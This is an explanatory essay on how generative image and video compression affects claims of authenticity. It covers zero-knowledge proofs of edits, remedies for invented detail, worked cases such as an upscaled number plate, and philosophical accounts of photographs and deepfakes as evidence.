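Hardly anyone publishes a photograph exactly as the camera signed it. When editing software signs the new version, viewers have to trust the software, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. It is a piece of data that convinces anyone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For a photograph, the statement is

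there exists a picture X such that the camera's signature on X is valid and Y = f(X)

where Y is the published picture and f is a permitted edit, such as a crop. The editor knows X and makes the proof. The reader checks it without seeing X, which may show a face that the editor had good reason to cut out.

To make the proof, software rewrites the edit as equations between whole numbers. Suppose a greyscale conversion weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. A pixel with the values 100, 150 and 50 gives 123.65, which rounds to 124. As an equation,

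299 × 100 + 587 × 150 + 114 × 50 = 1,000 × 124 − 350

and the proof also has to establish that the remainder, −350, is small enough for the rounding to be right. The proof system combines millions of such equations into one short check. It also has to prove that X matches the hash that the camera signed.

Proving an edit now takes less computation, though still a lot for a phone. The slowest single edit in *ZK-IMG* (2022) took 82 seconds to prove for a high-definition picture and 8.1 milliseconds to check. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) proves a crop and a greyscale conversion of a 33-megapixel photograph in 6.6 minutes on a laptop, using 27 gigabytes of memory. The system it improves on could not handle more than 4 megapixels on the same laptop. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs to common video edits by writing the edits as matrix multiplications,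 and *Eva* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) covers video that has passed through a conventional lossy codec. For cropping alone, *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) offers a signature that takes less computation and survives the crop without any such proof.

These systems require trust in nothing but the camera, and their proofs cover only the edit. A proof that a crop was permitted is still valid if the crop removes a man with a gun. Viewers would also need software that can interpret the proofs, and according to Awan and Collomosse, C2PA has no standard assertion for them.

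### Could a proof cover a neural decoder?

In principle, f could be a neural codec. The proof could then fix the decoder's weights, settings and noise along with the file, whereas a hard binding fixes only the file.

Proving neural networks has taken a lot of computation. *ZKTorch* (2025) breaks a network into basic operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, and proves each one. A network can need up to 100,000 of these small proofs, and it folds many of them together. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports that a proof for a small deepfake detector processing a single frame takes 15 seconds on a computing cluster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports close to 15 minutes for a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, and identifies the computation needed to make proofs as the obstacle.

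The newest proof systems for language models are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a model with 32 billion parameters, for a text of 4,096 tokens (word pieces), in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. HiFiC has 180 million parameters, so the size of an image decoder is no longer the obstacle. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that ratio, if a decoder takes a little over a second to reconstruct a phone photograph, the proof would take about a minute. This is a guess, because the networks and machines differ, and nobody has published such a proof for an image codec.

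Two practical problems would remain. The first is that the proofs are large. Solberg's takes up 135 megabytes or more. He reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, makes proofs of about 19 megabytes and keeps the model's weights secret, but that is still over seventy times the size of the picture. The second is that a proof needs one definite answer, while ordinary neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary slightly between machines. Solberg therefore replaced the model with a whole-number version, which chose the same next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. The JPEG committee's work on making every device decode JPEG AI identically would help with this second problem.

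Even a fast, small proof would show only that the van's number plate came out of the approved codec, which turned the 8 into a 6. Readers want to know whether the published picture is close to the signed one. A proof could address this without involving the network, by showing that every small block of Y differs from the same block of X by less than some limit. Awan and Collomosse already prove that two lists of numbers are close without revealing one of them. For lists of 64 numbers, as in a block of eight by eight pixels, a proof took 0.58 seconds. Doing the blocks of a twelve-megapixel photograph one at a time would take about 30 hours, but a system like that of Greiner and colleagues, which handles all pixels together, could probably do it in minutes.

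Suppose the limit is a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 20 brightness steps per block. If a quarter of a block's pixels change by 100 steps, as they might when a stroke disappears from an 8, the difference is 50 and the proof fails, as it should. But grass that the decoder has redrawn at random, as in the earlier example with pixels of 0 and 100, differs by about 71 and fails too. A limit strict enough to protect digits rejects most invented texture, so the codec would have to use bits on grass whose exact detail doesn't matter to viewers. To apply the strict limit only to digits, someone would have to tell the software where they are.

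### Who has to cooperate

| Remedy | Who must cooperate | What someone must keep or send | Does the bandwidth saving survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery network in the photograph | The phone maker, and every service that passes the file on | 180 kilobytes in the file | Partly, and only if nobody re-encodes the picture |
| Adjustable decoder | The codec's designers and the viewer's app | Nothing extra | Yes |
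| Original on request | The messaging app, and whoever holds the original | The original, plus a 32-byte hash with the copy | Yes, if few people ask |
| Map from repeated decoding | The viewer's app | Nothing extra, but several decodings | Yes |
| Map from the sender | The apps at both ends | About 1.5 kilobytes | Yes |
| Signed sensor readings | The camera maker and the photographer | About 18 megabytes | Only if the readings stay with the photographer |
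| Proof of permitted edits | The camera maker, the editor and the viewer's app | The signed picture, privately, and a proof | Yes for simple edits; not for neural decoders at present proof sizes |

A person who has only the received file can use an adjustable decoder or a map from repeated decoding to learn that the plate is doubtful. They can learn that it showed an 8 only if somebody took steps to preserve that information by the time the app compressed the picture. The least demanding such step is to keep a hash and provide the original on request, but this depends on a messaging service that gains from smaller files and loses little when a digit is wrong. Signed sensor readings don't depend on the service, but they help only a photographer who owns a camera that can produce them and has kept the readings.

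## Which claims of authenticity can still be supported?

A photograph can still be good evidence that a crowd gathered in a square even if a number plate in it can't be trusted. Someone who asks whether the photograph is authentic may want to know whether the crowd was there, who sent the picture, or whether it still shows everyone who was in the scene. Generative processing badly weakens the evidence for some of these claims and barely affects the evidence for others.

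### Seven claims

| Claim | What generative processing does to it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: this device or sender produced it | Little, except that the receiver's decoder also shapes the picture | A valid signature from the device or sender; confirmation from the sender through another channel |
| Integrity: the file has not changed since someone signed it | Re-encoding makes a new file, so the claim fails; decoding leaves it true whatever the picture shows | A hash that matches the signed one |
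| Event: something of this kind took place before a camera | Little at moderate file sizes; if only a caption remains, a real scene and an invented one can look the same | A signature made at capture; independent recordings; witnesses |
| Control: this person was there and controlled the face or voice | Separates a person's appearance from the movements or text behind it | Movements or a voice that match known recordings; a call back on a known number; people who were with the person |
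| Words: someone spoke these words | Usually preserves them, but software may fill in lost sound, and the lips may be a generator's estimate | A recording on the speaker's device; the transmitted sound data; people who heard the words |
| Detail: this particular detail is as it was | May replace it with one that is sharp and wrong | A version from before the generative step; another recording of the same detail |
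| Completeness: nothing relevant is missing | May drop small objects and cover the gap | The whole earlier version; recordings from other angles |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. When a camera app signs a photograph of a deepfake on a screen, the signature correctly supports the claims about origin and integrity, although the event shown in the deepfake never happened.

Cameras have never guaranteed a complete record. Joshua Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) gives the example of a group photograph that leaves one person outside the frame, so that viewers infer the person was absent. Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) mentions the journalist Max Holland's theory that the first shot in the assassination of John F. Kennedy came before Abraham Zapruder switched on his camera, and that investigators went wrong by trying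 to fit all three shots into his film. Viewers can allow for gaps like these because they know that a picture has edges and a film has a beginning. A generative decoder can leave a gap in the middle of a picture and fill it with plausible detail, such as stone steps, that viewers may not recognize as invented.

### A photograph sent with a generative codec

Suppose the bystander sends the photograph of the square through a messaging app that compresses it to 0.17 bits per pixel and signs the compressed file. The recipient can check where the file came from and whether it has changed since it was signed. The claim that the event happened also has good support, because the 255-kilobyte file is more than large enough to record the layout of the square and the mass of people on the steps.

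Whether the file can support a claim that a particular man was there depends on how large he appears. If his face fills a third of the frame, an encoder that spreads its bits evenly gives it about 85 kilobytes. A 40-by-40-pixel face on the steps gets about 34 bytes, as much as a short line of text, and the recipient would have no good basis for identifying anyone from it.

The recipient can't vouch for the van's plate, the slogans on distant placards or the number of people present. They can safely report that a crowd gathered in the square, but not that "only about fifty people came," because that claim depends on the image showing everyone who was there. In Hofer and Böhme's invented case, the colleague in London made a claim of the second kind and needed the photojournalist's original to support it.

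### A call rebuilt from keypoints

Rini imagines a politician who joins a television news programme by video call and says something offensive. Her staff then insist she was nowhere near a camera and that an actor used real-time deepfake software to imitate her face and voice. Commentators argue for days over a lip movement and a partial blink.

If the call went through a face-reenactment codec, neither the lip nor the blink could show whether it was genuine, because the broadcaster's generator would have synthesized both either way.

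The staff are disputing who controlled the face. If the call service kept the motion data, it could use that data to check. The broadcaster probably kept only the finished video, but an analyst could still compare its facial movements with known footage of her. Ordinary evidence, such as the location of her phone or the testimony of people who were with her, may be better than either.

Now suppose the staff concede that she made the call but deny that she used a particular word. The evidence then has to come from the sound, ideally from a recording on her own device, because the lip movements in the video are an estimate. If she admits the word but denies that she smirked as she said it, the motion data for that moment matter most. An analyst could feed them to several generators, and if all of them produced a smirk, it probably came from the data rather than from a generator. The sender's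 software could still have misjudged her expression.

Viewers also couldn't rule out that an aide had come in and stood behind her after the sender transmitted the source picture.

### A number plate in an upscaled frame

Suppose a shop's security camera films a white van leaving a burglary, and an upscaler turns the van's blurred plate into six sharp characters. The International Documentary Association describes this kind of enhancement as a move from "restoring what is there to generating what could plausibly be there". A signature from the camera would support claims about the origin and integrity of the original video but not of the enlarged frame.

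Reading a licence plate depends almost entirely on fine detail. If the recorded pixels narrow each of a plate's six characters to two equally likely candidates, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible plates. The upscaler displays one of them, which has a 1.6 per cent chance of being right and looks just as sharp when it is wrong. Even an upscaler that got each character right 90 per cent of the time would have only a 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, chance of getting the whole plate right.

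The blurred frame is more useful than the sharp one. An investigator could look up all 64 candidates in the vehicle register and might find that only one belongs to a white van of that model. The recorded pixels and the register would then support that plate number without the upscaler. Other frames might rule out more candidates, but none of this would show who was driving.

### Photographs as traces

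Philosophers have long asked why a photograph is better evidence than a painting. Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, defends the realism of photography against critics who point to its distortions and the photographer's control over the result. He claims that people literally see their dead relatives when they look at photographs of them, much as they see distant things through a telescope.

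*On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, by Cohen and Meskin, sets out Kendall Walton's reasons for thinking that we see things through photographs. What a photograph shows depends on the scene, so if a frowning ancestor had smiled, her photograph would have looked different. That would be true whatever the photographer believed, whereas a painter paints what the painter thinks is there. And when people mistake one thing for another in a photograph, the two things usually do look alike. Other philosophers in this tradition call photographs traces of their subjects.

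By this test, a decoded photograph can be a trace of some things it shows and not others. If no van had stood in the square, the picture would have shown no van, so it is a trace of the van. But if the encoder would have produced the same file whether a digit on the plate was an 8 or a 6, the picture would have been the same with either digit, so it is not a trace of the digit.

A detail in a photo can be accurate even if the camera didn't record it. According to BusinessGhana's *Is your phone altering your memories?*, Samsung trained an AI to recognize the Moon and fill in detail that the camera can't pick up. The added craters may well be correct, because the same side of the Moon always faces Earth. But if a new crater had formed the night before, the phone would probably not have shown it.

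The test about beliefs does not separate recorded detail from invented detail, because a decoder has no beliefs about the van. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2025) makes a similar point about pictures generated from text prompts, whose resemblance to real people or things does not depend on what the user believes. The test about likeness doesn't help much either, since an 8 and a 6 look alike. Only dependence on the scene distinguishes recorded detail from invented detail, and a viewer can't observe that dependence in the finished picture.

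A reenacted call is a trace of live movements and an earlier source picture, both of which are the caller's own if the call is honest. If an impostor is animating a victim's picture, Walton's account implies that viewers see the impostor's smile on the victim's skin. This result is odd, but it accurately describes the deception.

Cohen and Meskin deny that people see through photographs. They argue that seeing an object requires a process that carries information about where the object is relative to the viewer, and a photograph of a grandmother looks the same wherever its owner takes it. They attribute the authority of photographs to how viewers classify them. Viewers recognize a picture as a photograph and believe that photographs carry reliable information about how things looked. A faithful portrait may carry as much information, but viewers classify it as a painting and know that paintings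 can be inaccurate.

This explains better than Walton's theory why an invented digit misleads. A generative decoder is trained to produce output that looks like a photograph, so viewers give the plate the same weight as any legible plate in a photograph. Cohen and Meskin add that this weight depends on how people have used pictures in the past, so it can change. Millière (2022) argues that media made with deep learning already challenge traditional ways of classifying pictures and recordings.

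### How much information a video carries

Fallis writes in *Seeing is not believing* that videos are "often the next best thing" to being present at an event. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trusted videos partly because faking one took so much time and money. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry.

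His measure comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) sets it out. A signal R carries information about a state of affairs S if R is more likely when S is the case than when it isn't. The larger this ratio, the more information R carries:

P(R | S) / P(R | not S)

In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) explains the idea with Fallis's snake example. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have similar colours. Where these king snakes are common, the colours are a less reliable sign of venom, although the coral snakes have not changed.

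Video also becomes weaker evidence as fakes become more common. Suppose a clip of a politician taking a bribe would appear in 50 of every 100 cases in which she took one, and in 1 of every 1,000 cases in which she did not. The clip is then 500 times as likely to appear if she took the bribe as if she did not. If better tools make fakes ten times as common, the ratio for the same clip falls to 50.

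Fallis was concerned with fabricated events, but the measure works for any claim in the table. In the earlier serial number example, the file left a 60 per cent chance that a digit was an 8. An ideal generative decoder shows an 8 in 60 per cent of such cases, whichever digit the original had. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so the sharp 8 adds no information beyond what was in the file. But the same decoded picture can have a ratio in the thousands for the claim that it shows a metal plate with engraved numbers.

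How much a viewer can learn from a file also depends on what they can tell apart, so someone with an adjustable decoder can learn more than someone who has only the sharp version.

Harris argues that fakes can threaten knowledge even when a viewer never encounters one, because they need only probably exist in the viewer's surroundings. He refers to a well-known philosophical puzzle, usually told about a driver who passes through an area full of painted barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* discusses a related worry, that the mere possibility of fakery weakens the support authentic videos give to beliefs. Someone who correctly reads an 8 in a decoded picture of a license plate is in much the same position as the driver if the decoder would have been just as likely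 to show an 8 when the real digit was a 6.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* accepts that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but denies that the threat is serious. It compares photographs with animal signals, which several safeguards keep reliable despite mimics. Parent birds and their young both benefit from honest begging, so the young have little reason to deceive. Some signals are physically hard to fake, like the vibration by which a spider reveals its weight to a rival. Others burden fakers more than honest senders, and some animals punish cheats. The paper finds similar safeguards in photography, since most people who share pictures want accurate ones, cameras work largely automatically, convincing fakes take skill, and news organizations punish photographers who manipulate their work.

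The argument that fakes are hard to make has become much weaker. According to the paper, a convincing deepfake needs a graphics processor, editing skills and plenty of footage. By 2026, a phone could generate missing detail in a few seconds, and anyone with a chatbot could produce an enhanced still like the one from Minneapolis.

The other safeguards protect against dishonest senders, but miscompression can happen even when everyone is honest. The photojournalist and her colleague both wanted an accurate picture. Automatic operation doesn't protect against an error that the automatic step itself introduces, such as a changed digit. Altering a picture can also now save resources instead of using them, because a codec needs fewer bits when the decoder guesses at missing detail.

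The paper is also right that people can go on trusting decoded photographs for ordinary purposes, as long as they check further when a wrong detail would have serious consequences. Errors in most of the detail that decoders invent do viewers little harm. Bees and other pollinators may likewise keep visiting a type of flower even if many of the flowers are mimics without pollen, provided that a wasted visit does them little harm.

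### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini is more interested in how recordings help keep testimony reliable. Most knowledge of public events comes from other people's reports, and she calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for those reports. Recordings can correct false testimony afterwards, as the White House tapes did after Richard Nixon had denied any part in the Watergate cover-up. They also discourage false testimony, because anyone who describes a public event knows that someone may have filmed it. Rini considers this deterrent effect more important.

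Nixon's tape mattered because it showed that he had spoken certain words, and a speech codec at a reasonable bitrate would normally have preserved his voice and the words. For small details, though, a recording can discredit an honest witness. A woman might truthfully testify that a van's plate showed an 8 when the only surviving copy of the photograph shows a sharp 6. Rini feared that people would stop believing recordings that expose liars. Generative decoders add the danger that people will believe a recording that wrongly contradicts a truthful witness.

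A second recording can help in such a dispute. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign said no camera had captured his campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, grabbing a reporter's arm. Journalists then found two videos from different angles that showed it. Rini expects such evidence to become weaker once anyone can quickly fake a matching video. A second recording should remain strong evidence against accidental error, because two phones at different angles will rarely lose the same detail by chance.

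Agreement between recordings from two phones is weaker evidence if both phones use the same decoder. If a codec tends to lighten dark skin, a dozen recordings made with it may all show the same wrong skin tone. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people have sometimes given marginalized groups a way to confront a disbelieving public. Such an error would do the most harm to people who have relied most on recordings to be believed.

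Rini expects recordings to eventually lose their special status and become one more kind of testimony, only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made them. This account applies well to pasted-in objects and cloned voices, but less well to a digit invented by compression, because nobody testified to what the digit was.

### Trust in a practice

Habgood-Coote replies that recordings never had the independence that Rini credits them with. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of instruments, in which someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, and on the standards they followed, though not on a particular speaker. In the same way, a photograph is trustworthy if the people who make, process and publish photographs follow suitable norms. Deepfakes weaken that practice by degrees, but misleading edits and old clips with new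 captions had already weakened it.

Nineteenth-century photographers often combined a landscape with a separate negative of the sky, sometimes using the same sky in several pictures. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert sold photographs of its supposed atrocities that he had assembled from posed actors, street scenes and pasted-in heads. In 1884 a writer in *Photographic News* stated that every newspaper photograph was altered in some way before publication. By the late 1890s, reporters had begun to use "fake" as an insult, and news photographers later built a professional identity around not faking. Photographs were no harder to manipulate than before, but a news photographer who faked one now risked damaging his career.

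This account focuses on the people between the camera and the viewer, where the three cases go wrong. The photojournalist could follow every newsroom rule and still deliver a false picture of the crowd, because the rules that mattered were those of the codec's designers and the app's developers. HiFiC's developers followed a sensible norm when they advised against using it for important documents. YouTube either had no comparable rule in 2025 or ignored it when it altered Shorts without telling their creators.

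Habgood-Coote also describes a close precedent for biased decoders. Until the 1980s, manufacturers calibrated film and its processing to show white skin accurately, using reference cards that featured white women. Photographs therefore misrepresented people with darker skin, even when the photographer didn't intend it. A codec trained mainly on white faces misrepresents them in the same way, and the people who design and test the process are again responsible.

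Norms work only if someone notices when people break them. Rivals and readers could expose a newspaper that pasted heads onto other people's bodies. But when a decoder turns an 8 into a 6, the engineer, the sender and the recipient may all not notice.

### If every photograph is processed

Some people conclude from this history that nothing fundamental has changed. In 1903 the photographer Edward Steichen wrote that "every photograph is a fake from start to finish". Today, BusinessGhana reports, each press of a phone's camera button starts a series of algorithms, and the results are mostly faithful. Earlier alarms look exaggerated in hindsight, because courts, newspapers and families went on using photographs. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed spirits, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph any more. In 1985 a magazine announced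 on its cover that digital retouching had ended photography as evidence of anything.

Authenticity cannot realistically require that a photograph be unprocessed, and knowing that a neural network was used is little help in judging a recording's accuracy. Habgood-Coote's broad definition of a deepfake covers any recording made partly with deep learning, including a photograph taken with AI autofocus. He accepts this awkward consequence, but it is a good reason to assess particular claims about a recording instead of asking whether deep learning was used to make it.

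A decoder that invents clean detail removes the visible sign that a detail is uncertain. Suppose 100 photographs each include a digit that is equally likely to be an 8 or a 6, and in ten of them the compressed file has too little information to tell which. JPEG produces 90 clear digits and ten smudges, while a generative decoder produces 100 clear digits, about five of them wrong. Someone who must name every digit will make about five errors with either set, because they have to guess at the ten smudges.

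The person with the JPEGs, however, knows which ten digits are guesses and can leave them out or ask for better copies, while the person with the decoded pictures has five errors among 100 convincing digits and can't tell where they are. By Fallis's measure, a clear 8 in this idealized JPEG could not have come from a 6, so the ratio has no upper limit. The generative decoder shows an 8 for 95 per cent of the real 8s and 5 per cent of the real 6s, a ratio of 19. On average, the JPEGs provide 0.9 bits about each digit and the decoded pictures about 0.71, because the generative decoder discards the information about which digits are in doubt.

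Hand retouching could be as hard to see as an error introduced by generative compression. But a photographer who added a sky from another picture knew about it, and someone with doubts could ask. When a codec produces a wrong digit, no one chose it, so there may be no one to ask. The Xerox scanners that swapped 6s and 8s are therefore a closer precedent than Appert or Steichen, and a user needed the original documents to expose those errors.

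Generative compression therefore weakens claims of authenticity, but much less than predictions of collapse suggest. It mainly affects claims about detail, completeness, and control in live calls. *Ethics of computational photography* recommends disclosing when software has computed an image. Since phones compute nearly every image, a general notice would appear on almost all of them and would not help anyone tell whether a digit was an 8 or a 6. A more useful notice would mark the parts that a generative model supplied.

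### Genuine footage dismissed as "AI"

In late 2018, Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents said the video was machine-generated, and the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Rini thinks the video probably wasn't a deepfake, since Bongo later reappeared. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit that wrongdoers gain from this kind of doubt the "liar's dividend". Harris adds that such doubt makes lying less risky in general, because liars have less to fear from footage that contradicts them.

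Generative compression makes a false denial easier because part of it can be true. If the politician in the reenacted call says that AI made the video, she is right about nearly every frame, and a detector will flag it as AI-generated. She wants her audience to infer that she never spoke the words, but that doesn't follow. An interviewer could ask whether she denies making the call, saying the words or making the facial expression. Each answer would commit her to a specific claim that other evidence can contradict.

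A denial is also a signal, and Fallis's measure applies to it. Suppose that people always denounce fake videos of themselves. If false denials are risky, perhaps 20 in 100 people caught on genuine video will try one, so a denial is five times as likely when the video is fake. A viewer who thought there was a 1 per cent chance of fakery should then raise that estimate to about 5 per cent. If false denials carry almost no risk and 80 in 100 people try one, a denial is only 1.25 times as likely when the video is fake, and the viewer's estimate should stay close to 1 per cent. The more often people falsely claim that genuine video is AI-generated, the less such a claim should count by itself.

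Rini doubts that audiences will be that careful. She expects them to split along party lines over each disputed recording, and she worries most about people who come to distrust all recordings by reflex.

People who defend genuine recordings can make them easier to discredit by claiming too much. If a newspaper calls a decoded photograph of a protest authentic without qualification, an opponent can use one wrong number plate to discredit the whole picture. The newspaper would be harder to attack if it said the photograph shows a crowd in the square that afternoon, pointed to two other recordings of the same crowd, and warned that distant faces and lettering may be wrong.
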